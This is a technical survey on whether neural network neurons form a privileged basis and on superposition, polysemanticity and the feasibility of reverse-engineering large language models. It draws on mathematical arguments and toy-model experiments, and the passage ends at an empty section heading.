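# Privileged directions in neural networks and the feasibility of reverse-engineering large models

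## Neurons, directions and what it means for a basis to be privileged

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. People write the procedure that trains it, but not the rules it ends up following, which are contained in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a network gets from input to output, using the parameters and the numbers the network computes along the way. Two recurring questions in the field are whether the individual numbers in those lists mean anything on their own or only the pattern across the whole list does, and whether anyone could take a large network apart completely and explain how it works.

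The question of whether individual neurons correspond to concepts predates language models by decades. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) credits Smolensky (1986) with the point that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with its individual neurons. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar debate in neuroscience. One tradition looks for single cells that respond to specific features, such as the orientation of an edge. Another holds that features are represented by patterns of activity across a whole population of cells, each of which helps to represent many features.

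### What a network holds while it runs

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token then gets its own vector, an ordered list of numbers that the network updates from the first layer to the last. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel and reports that it has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result back, but the stream does no processing itself.

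Two kinds of layer take turns. Attention layers move information from one token to another. MLP layers (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token separately. If h is a token's residual vector, then an MLP layer in its standard form adds this to it:

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ and the offsets b₁ turn h into a longer list, typically four times as long. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. A simple and common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally, W₂ and b₂ return the list to the width of the residual stream.

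Each entry of the long list is a neuron, and the number that comes out of σ is the neuron's output. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinearity, and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result. An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while processing one input. The residual stream is one kind of activation vector, and the outputs of an MLP layer's neurons form another. Some authors also use "neurons" for the entries of the residual stream, but "coordinates" is safer because no nonlinearity acts on those entries one by one.

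### Axes and rotations

If a layer has only two units, its activation vector can be plotted as a point on graph paper. A picture of a cat might give the point (5, 0) and a picture of a car (0, 5). A basis is a set of axes that gives every point its coordinates. The printed axes of the graph paper, one per unit, are the native basis, in which the computer stores the numbers.

We can rotate the axes without moving the points. If the first new axis runs in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the second in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), the cat's coordinates become (4, −3) and the car's become (3, 4). Both points are still 5 units from the origin and about 7.1 units from each other, so any analysis that depends only on distances and angles gives the same answer as before. But the first coordinate, which was nonzero for the cat and zero for the car on the native axes, is now nonzero for both pictures, and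 so is the second.

The same thing happens with thousands of axes. A rotation test checks whether the native axes are special by measuring something on them and then again on randomly rotated axes. If the two results agree, the native axes are arbitrary as far as that measurement goes.

### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers usually want to know about a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents and uses, such as the cat and the car above. A more precise definition has proved hard to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first is any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture such as "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". The second is any property that people understand, but that would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding system has picked up on and chemists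 have not. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote with the third in mind and conceded that it is slightly circular. It also ties features to neurons, which is awkward for anyone who wants to ask whether the two line up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, avoids that tie by defining a feature as a geometric structure among the activation vectors that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on behaviour related to that concept.

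In the simplest case, the geometric structure is a direction. An activation vector is then a sum of the directions for the features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

Directions need not coincide with individual neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of cats and to images of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept.

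A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each of very many features its own direction, though when one feature is present, others appear to be slightly present as well. If most features are absent most of the time, these small errors seldom add up, and the benefit of the extra capacity may outweigh them.

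Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron can fire on unrelated things. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces modern discussion of it to researchers who found such neurons when they looked inside networks. Superposition is the claim that a space holds more features than it has dimensions. On the turned axes of the graph paper, both coordinates respond to both cat and car, but there is no superposition because there are only two features in two dimensions. Bereska and Gavves list this kind of misalignment between features and axes among the possible causes of polysemanticity, along with superposition and redundancy that arises from noise during training. Superposition can also occur in a space that has no neurons, such as the residual stream.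 Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models, and finding polysemantic neurons does not prove it.

A circuit is a set of parts of a network, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. It describes how one thing leads to another in the network, whereas features and neurons describe what the network holds at one moment. The parts can be whole layers, attention heads (the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer), neurons or features. A standard example is a pair of attention heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

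### Four senses of "privileged"

A privileged basis is a set of axes that differs in some way from randomly rotated axes. Authors use the term for different kinds of difference, which causes much of their apparent disagreement.

In the original sense of the term, described by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, a basis is privileged when something in the architecture encourages features to align with its axes. The neurons of an MLP layer qualify because σ is applied to each of them separately. So do the tokens themselves and the attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each other token. The residual stream does not qualify, because layers read from it and write to it through matrices. One could rotate the stream, and rotate the matrices to match, without changing the model's behavior. This test can be applied from the architecture alone, without running the network. But the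 architecture only encourages alignment, and *Toy Models of Superposition* states explicitly that features in a privileged basis often fail to line up with the axes.

In the statistical sense, a basis is privileged if activation vectors look different along its axes than along random directions, whatever the network's design. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that if the axes are arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction relative to them. In a space of d dimensions, even a large feature then contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, so the coordinates of a vector should look like draws from a bell curve. A convenient measure is kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. A value clearly above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a value of 3 does not rule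 this out, since the features' own strengths might happen to follow a bell curve.

A basis is privileged in the convergent sense if the units of two networks, trained separately from different random starting points, match each other better than randomly rotated axes do. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way and extends the comparison to brains. The comparison doesn't require knowing what any unit represents, but two networks could agree on an axis that no person can interpret.

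Most people who ask whether neurons "mean something" are asking about content. In this sense, an axis is privileged if it lines up with a property that people can name, such as sentiment or grammatical number, more closely than a random direction would. De Varda and colleagues distinguish this sense from the convergent one and note that the content sense needs an outside target to compare against. Whether an axis counts as privileged therefore depends on which properties the researcher thought to include.

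*Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) gives another definition, that of an "objective-specific" privileged basis, whose axes must be unique and match the structure of the task on which the network trained. Readers learn little from a paper's claim that a basis is privileged unless they know which definition the paper uses.

A basis can be privileged architecturally without being privileged convergently. Suppose an MLP layer with two ReLU neurons represents three features, with cats at (5, 0), cars at (4, 3) and trees at (0, 5). The first neuron outputs 5 for a cat and 4 for a car, so it is polysemantic. The neuron basis is still architecturally privileged, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately wherever the features lie. Now suppose a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, places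 the features at other angles, so that its neurons match those of the first no better than random directions do. The basis is then not convergently privileged, although it is still architecturally privileged in both networks. Conversely, the residual stream has no architectural privilege, yet in large transformers a few of its coordinates, known as outlier dimensions, hold values up to twenty times larger than any other.

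Polysemanticity does not rule out privilege in the content sense either. De Varda and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to several things may still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of neurons would. They add that studying single units reveals no more than studying random directions if the axes are arbitrary, while methods that look only at distances and angles lose information if the axes are privileged.

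### From units to reverse engineering

The second question is whether people can reverse-engineer a large model, as a programmer may recover readable source code from a compiled program. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a network's parameters to the program's instructions and its activation vectors to the program's memory. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. A compiled program no longer has variable names, so the analyst must first decide which stretches of memory belong together as one variable, and then what each variable represents. Someone who studies a network must do the same with directions in activation space.

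Privileged bases matter to reverse engineering because an explanation needs units. A language model has far too many possible inputs to examine one at a time, and their number grows exponentially with input length. Its parameters are numerous but finite, and they describe its behaviour on every input. A person can use that description only by studying it piece by piece, which requires each piece to keep its meaning whatever the other pieces are doing. If neurons were such pieces, the hardest step, identifying the pieces, would already be done. In the view of Bereska and Gavves, complete interpretation would then be as tractable as characterising all the neurons and their connections.

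If the neurons are not such pieces, the project becomes harder but can continue. Olah likens a network whose features are spread across its neurons to a program with a strange memory layout, which an analyst can still decipher with more work. The units might be other directions, and the best-known tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In some special cases, researchers can do without intermediate units. Transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers are close enough to linear that researchers can describe their operations directly in terms of input tokens and output predictions.

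A privileged neuron basis would not by itself show that a large model can be reverse-engineered. "Privileged" is a comparative word, so an axis can track grammatical number better than a random axis does and still track it badly. Some neurons may be readable and others not. Even with a complete account of what each neuron represents, reverse-engineering the model would require knowing how the neurons affect each other across dozens of layers (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96), with thousands of neurons in each.

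Researchers usually describe those interactions as circuits, but the circuits they look for are narrow. Barez and colleagues distinguish between finding the smallest set of components that reproduces a chosen capability on a chosen set of prompts and tracing how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. Neither approach is meant to explain the whole model, and researchers disagree about what would count as understanding all of it.

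## Mathematical arguments about which directions can be special

We can determine whether a basis is privileged in the architectural sense by working out which changes of axes leave the network's behaviour unchanged, which doesn't require looking at any trained network.

### Rotating the residual stream

Take a transformer and a rotation matrix R as wide as its residual stream, and multiply every vector in the stream by R. An MLP layer computes the inputs to its neurons as W₁h + b₁, so we compensate by replacing W₁ with W₁Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The two rotations cancel:

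(W₁Rᵀ)(Rh) + b₁ = W₁h + b₁

Every neuron receives the same number as before. The layer adds its output to the rotated stream, so we also replace W₂ with RW₂ and b₂ with Rb₂. We make the corresponding changes to the matrices through which attention heads read from and write to the stream, the table that gives each token its starting vector, and the final matrix that turns the stream into predictions. At every layer the new stream is R times the old one, and the predictions are identical for every input.

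Most transformers also rescale a token's vector before each layer reads it. Dividing by the vector's length doesn't single out any direction, because rotations preserve length. Some models first subtract the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) but no individual coordinate. Elhage and colleagues give a more general version of the argument for word embeddings, which can be multiplied by any invertible matrix M without changing the network's output, as long as the next weights are multiplied by M⁻¹.

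So if coordinate 7 tracks sentiment in one model, there is a second model that behaves identically but in which coordinate 7 does not track sentiment. The argument does not determine which of the two models training will produce. Some training procedures adjust each parameter on its own scale and so treat the axes differently from other directions. These procedures could produce special coordinates that the architecture does not explain.

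### Why neurons are different

The same trick fails for the neurons of an MLP layer, because a nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, adjusting the surrounding matrices cannot, in general, compensate for the rotation.

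The only invertible matrices that commute with ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each one by its own positive number. We can apply such a matrix without changing the network's output, as long as the next matrix undoes the change. To see why no others commute, suppose an invertible matrix A satisfies ReLU(Ax) = A ReLU(x) for every x. If x is the i-th axis vector, the equation becomes ReLU(aᵢ) = aᵢ, where aᵢ is the i-th column of A, so no column has a negative entry. If x is the i-th axis vector minus the j-th, it becomes ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) = aᵢ, which is false in any row where both columns have a positive entry. Since A is invertible, each row therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and A can only reorder and rescale. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, only reordering commutes.

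This makes individual neurons special in a way that the coordinates of the residual stream are not. Features can therefore line up with neurons, but they don't have to, because W₂ can read any direction in the space of neuron outputs. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) report that researchers informally attribute the existence of interpretable neurons to elementwise nonlinearities. But they also clustered the activation vectors in an early layer of an image classifier and found 256 directions that scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than the layer's 256 neurons did.

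### What the data alone can identify

The data may determine where features lie if the architecture does not. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as relabelling.

Bell curves are the standard case in which this fails. Suppose two independent hidden quantities, s₁ and s₂, each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and we observe a linear mixture x = As. Plotted, the hidden points form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation Q. Since x also equals (AQᵀ)(Qs), the rotated quantities Qs, mixed by AQᵀ, explain every observation equally well. More data doesn't help, because both descriptions give x the same distribution.

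Other shapes do reveal their orientation. If s₁ and s₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and its corners show which way the axes run. Independent component analysis, a classical technique, uses this to recover independent sources up to order and scale, provided the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian (follows a bell curve).

Allowing nonlinear mixing removes that advantage. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves this. In a disentangled representation, each unit tracks a single underlying factor of the data, such as an object's colour or size. The paper shows that for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many other sets with the same distribution in which each new factor depends on all the old ones. The construction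 stretches each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotates the resulting round cloud, and then reverses the stretching. For the square, this produces another evenly filled square in which each coordinate depends on both of the original ones. For any model that fits the data with the true factors, another fits equally well with the mixtures, and no method can distinguish the two from the data alone.

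The authors also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. The theorem still allows neurons to align with features, but any alignment must come from something besides the distribution of the data. In a trained network, it could come from the nonlinearities, the training objective or the limits on the network's size.

### Assumptions that restore the axes

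Whittington and colleagues, who had both brains and machines in mind, proved in 2022 that a network works best when each independent factor has its own neurons, provided that activity cannot be negative and that both activity and connection weights use energy.

A small calculation shows why. Let two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each range evenly from −1 to 1, and measure energy use by the average squared activity. A neuron that tracks one factor needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, and two such neurons use about 2.67 in total. If the neurons instead track the diagonals, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, their activity has the same variance but dips to −1.41 at the corners of the square. Each neuron then needs a larger offset, and the total rises to about 4.67. The aligned arrangement uses less energy because the factors sometimes reach their extremes together. If they never did, and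 the points filled a diamond instead of a square, tracking the diagonals would use less energy. But the diagonals would then also be the independent factors, so the result depends heavily on the independence assumption.

Language models only partly meet these assumptions. Many current models have neurons that can produce negative outputs, unlike ReLU neurons. Training often penalises large weights but seldom penalises neuron activity. Features of text, such as "is in French" and "mentions Paris", are far from independent.

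Sparsity can also make some directions special. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that an activation vector equals Az, where the columns of A are feature directions and z lists how strongly each of M features is present. No entry of z is negative, and at most K are nonzero for any input. Rotating z generally fills in the zeros and makes some entries negative, which violates these conditions. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that z can be recovered if it is sparse enough and A is well behaved. But the columns of A may point anywhere relative to the neurons, so the theory supports searching for meaningful directions and gives no particular reason to interpret neurons one at a time.

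Recent theory also addresses why features should be linear. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies LeJEPA, a training method that needs no labels. It pulls the representations of related inputs together while keeping the overall distribution of representations round. The paper bounds how far the learned representation can be from a rotated copy of the true hidden variables, and the bound held in all its experiments. Recovery was much worse when the hidden variables did not move in a Gaussian way. On trajectories from a reinforcement-learning agent, one variable could be read from the representation fairly well (an R² of 0.71, where 1 is perfect) and another not at all (−0.03). Even in the favourable case, the guarantee holds only up to a rotation, so it gives a reason for features to be directions but not for those directions to line up with the axes.

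Experiments on language models have since cast doubt on the linear picture. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each produced one task but, when added together, produced an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a vector's direction represents one concept and its length represents that concept's intensity. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so they may be unlike anything that occurs when the model runs normally. But they show that a direction need not keep its meaning at every strength, and most of the capacity calculations below rely on the assumption that it does.

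### How many directions fit

If there are more linear features than dimensions, the features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the question is how close to right angles they can get.

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, where 0 means a right angle. The chance that its size exceeds a tolerance ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). Among m random directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so if m is below exp(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that exceed the tolerance is less than one, and some set of m directions has none. GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula guarantees that about 22 trillion directions can fit. With a tolerance of 0.05, it guarantees only about 2,200, fewer than the 12,288 that fit at exact right angles. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with d,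 but the exponent also depends on ε², so a modestly stricter tolerance can eliminate the advantage over exact right angles.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. A later layer can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, but every other feature that is present adds a small error. If k features are present in d dimensions and their errors have random signs, the total error is about √(k/d). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for a single reading. With 100 features present in 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.16, against a signal of 1. If all 100 errors had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, which is larger than the signal.

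Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate the width needed to rule out such bad cases. They distinguish two claims that researchers often conflate. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a weighted sum of their directions, and linearly accessible if an inner product with some probe vector recovers each feature's strength to within a fixed error. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough to recover m features of which at most k are present. If every feature must be linearly accessible, a width of order k² log m is enough, and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the required width when any decoding algorithm is allowed, and roughly quadruples it when features must be linearly accessible.

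The lower bound barely changes if the probe can also add an offset and apply a nonlinearity to its weighted sum, as a neuron does. Exponentially many features can still fit, but only if few are present at once.

Garg and colleagues also show that one feature's probe must be nearly perpendicular to another feature's direction. The two feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other, contrary to the usual picture. For example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" can lie close together, and a probe for "cat" will still read it perfectly if the probe is at right angles to "happy". Similar directions are therefore not enough to show that a network confuses two features.

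### Storing features and computing with them

A network has to combine features as well as store them, and a layer can tolerate less superposition when it has to combine features than when it only stores them.

The standard test case is to compute the logical AND of every pair among m yes-or-no features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). That takes about m²/2 neurons, each with a single clear meaning. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, used far fewer by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features, with an offset that keeps its output at zero unless at least two of them are present. The average output of all the neurons connected to both A and B then shows whether both features are present. If they are, all of those neurons fire. If C and D are present instead, only the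 few neurons also connected to C and D fire, so the average stays near zero. When few features are present at a time, the number of neurons can grow more slowly than m, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains all the ANDs in this readable form.

None of the neurons in such a layer has a single meaning, even though ReLU acts on each of them separately.

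However, the savings appear only when m, the number of features, is very large. For the simplest version, with inputs that are not in superposition, the proof uses a width of order (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the permitted error. If we take the unstated constant to be 1 and allow an error of 0.1, then 10,000 features need about 5 billion neurons, about a hundred times as many as using one neuron per pair. The two methods need the same number of neurons at about 400,000 features, and at a million the superposition method needs almost four times fewer. The theorem is therefore no evidence that superposition helps at small sizes, though a better construction could show that it does.

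Li and colleagues give more precise figures for a related quantity, the width the stored vector needs if each AND has its own readout unit. For a million features of which 20 are present, their leading-order formulas give between about 3,200 and 5,400 dimensions, depending on how the units' thresholds are set and what counts as success. Those are realistic widths for a residual stream, so on these figures the stream could hold the information. But a million features form 500 billion pairs, and no network has enough neurons to give each pair its own unit.

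Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the number of neurons needed to compute features in superposition. For a broad class of tasks, the number of neurons must grow at least about as fast as the square root of the number of features computed, whereas storing the features needs a width that grows only with the logarithm of their number.

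A large network can fit far fewer small networks in superposition if it has to run them through several layers than if one layer only has to store their values. The Alignment Forum post *Circuits in Superposition 2* considers T small networks, each d neurons wide, packed into one large network D neurons wide, with at most z of them in use on any input. It estimates that the largest possible T is D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. If D = 10,000 and d = 4, the large network could fit 2,500 small networks by giving each its own neurons. Superposition raises that to about 62,500 when 10 are in use at a time, but with 50 in use the estimate is 2,500 again, so superposition gives no gain. A layer of the same width that only had to store the small networks' values could hold those of about 9 trillion, with 10 in use.

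The difference comes from noise that builds up between layers. Signals from the small networks in use leak into idle ones that share neurons with them. At the next layer, the idle networks' weights turn the leaked signal into noise that feeds back into the networks in use. This doesn't happen until the second layer, so experiments with a single layer of computation miss the largest source of error. The construction in the post still works because the flat part of ReLU removes most of the noise and each small network uses only a small share of the neurons.

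### Linsefors's argument against superposition in neurons

If storage takes few resources and computation takes many, networks may use superposition for storage and avoid it for computation. Linsefors (2026) takes this view in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. Her claim is limited to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. She gives four reasons.

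One argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2*, whose calculations support a weaker claim. Noise builds up from layer to layer, but the post describes a network that keeps it under control as long as few circuits are in use. Hänni and colleagues also insert layers that clean up errors, and prove that a network of width d can then imitate a deep, sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. Interference therefore limits how much superposition a network can use, but doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't determine whether the residual stream or the neurons should be free of superposition.

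That depends on her point that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Counting supports this. Each of GPT-3's 96 MLP layers has 49,152 neurons, so about 4.7 million neurons write to a stream with 12,288 dimensions, or 384 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, their output directions would have to overlap. Within a single layer, there are only four neurons per dimension of the stream. This is a good argument for superposition in the stream, but for the neurons it shows only that the need for compression is lower. If 200,000 different computations would be useful in a layer, 49,152 neurons would still be too few to have one for each.

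Linsefors also thinks that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile, because it uses neurons that could have done something else. The theorems that show a net gain are about networks of unlimited size. Small trained networks offer some support for her view. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, re-examined a model that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons and concluded that it probably did not do so by superposition. In another small model, described in the post *Computation in Superposition*, training produced some neurons that used superposition and some that did not. Nobody has measured how many neurons error correction uses in a large language model, so this is the least certain of her four reasons.

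Her remaining reason is empirical. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* introduced VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simple parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Linsefors, who helped develop VPD, points out that it finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each part is one computation, there are enough neurons for each computation to have its own. But the count is evidence only if VPD would have found more parts than neurons if they existed, and if it doesn't merge computations that usually occur together.

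A fact may not need its own neuron, which would answer the objection that language models appear to know more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MLP layer that stores F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Capacity then depends on the number of weights, and one of GPT-3's MLP layers has about 1.2 billion. A fact could emerge from a combination of neurons that each track something broader, such as a country or a profession. Whether this is superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a feature with its own direction.

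Direct observations of neurons have not settled the matter either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One would expect this result if neurons were not in superposition, but also if they were, because superposition works best for features that are seldom present together.

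Even if Linsefors is right, individual neurons may not be readable. A layer can have exactly as many features as neurons, with all of the features lying between the neuron axes. Features will align with neurons only if something favours it, such as the energy costs that Whittington and colleagues assumed. Superposition in the stream would still complicate the connections between aligned neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that perfectly interpretable units must still communicate through the narrow stream, where their directions overlap. Two units that never interact on real text can therefore appear strongly connected, and a person reading the weights could mistake that connection for part of a circuit.

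## Training experiments that create or remove special directions

Inspecting a trained network can show that a direction is unusual, but usually not why. To find the cause, researchers train networks that differ in one respect, such as the data, the activation function or the training procedure, and compare the results.

### A toy model of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a vector h with only m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

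h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The i-th column of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error for each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. Importance represents how much a feature helps with a task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful for telling dog breeds apart.

Without the final ReLU, a network with m dimensions keeps the m most important features at right angles to one another and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the number of features it represents depends on their sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave the network two dimensions and five features of varying importance. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in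 each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If all five directions have length 1 and b is zero, a feature that is present alone at full strength has a reading of 1. Its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the remaining two have readings of −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. A slightly negative b can remove much of the 0.31 as well. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.62. The pentagon therefore works only if features seldom occur together. At 90% sparsity, about 8% of inputs contain two or more of the five.

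The network switches abruptly between such arrangements as sparsity or importance changes. With two features and one dimension, for example, the best solution jumps between ignoring one feature and placing the two at opposite ends of the line. The least important features are the first to share dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as dividing a budget, in which each feature gets between zero and one dimension's worth of capacity. Correlations between features also affect the arrangement. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together ended up at right angles where there was room, and features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

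### When features line up with neurons

The pentagon has no particular alignment with individual neurons. No nonlinearity acts on h, so the network would work equally well with the pentagon rotated to any angle. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Features then lined up with neurons to a degree that depended on sparsity. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When features were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron and the next three shared the other two. When features were present less than about 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic.

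A weakness of this set-up is that copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle. Where possible, training produces a network that bypasses it, for example by raising the neurons' offsets until their inputs are always positive and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also used a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. The exact solution, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature. When features were present 30% of the time or more, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 10% a few were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic.

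In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest outputs come from its main feature, while its weaker outputs have a mixture of causes. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most would mistake it for a monosemantic one.

Some neurons shared features unequally. One might have input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. Each feature's own path then has the right overall strength, but A disturbs B's output by a factor of 4, while B disturbs A's by only ¼. A second neuron suppresses B's output whenever A would disturb it, and the final ReLU removes what is left. Understanding either neuron therefore requires looking at both.

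The same architecture can produce readable or unreadable neurons depending on the data, which makes it hard to apply the result to a language model. Elhage and colleagues chose how many features there were, how rare each was and how much it mattered, but nobody knows these things for real text. Their networks also had to recover or transform every feature, whereas a real layer can discard information that later layers don't need. The researchers suspected that some of the neat geometry was peculiar to the toy model, and wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The experiments do show that superposition can arise through ordinary training, and that rare features encourage it.

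Elhage and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons at each level of sparsity and showed only the one with the lowest error. A company that trains a large language model, by contrast, generally keeps whatever its one full-length run produces, including any accidents.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

One such accident produces polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. They used a network much like the first toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the sum of the neurons' absolute activities.

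The penalty makes the neuron axes special because the sum changes when a vector rotates relative to them. The sum is 5 for the vector (5, 0) but about 7.1 for the same vector rotated by 45 degrees. The penalty also concentrates each feature on a single neuron. At the start of training, every neuron has a small random weight for each feature. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. The largest weight therefore outgrows the others, which shrink to zero.

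With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of having their largest starting weight on the same neuron. In half of those cases the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and one of them has to move. In the other half, the neuron goes positive for one feature and negative for the other, so the output ReLU can separate them perfectly and training does not push them apart. With n features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/4m. For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Training runs across this range matched the formula well.

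The calculation assumes that no input contains more than one feature. If two features that share a neuron were both present, they would cancel out, which would push training to separate them. So the formula probably overstates the problem for features that often occur together. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

Accidents of this kind are another reason polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), proving it requires recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions, and a list of neuron labels doesn't do that.

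### Activation functions without preferred axes

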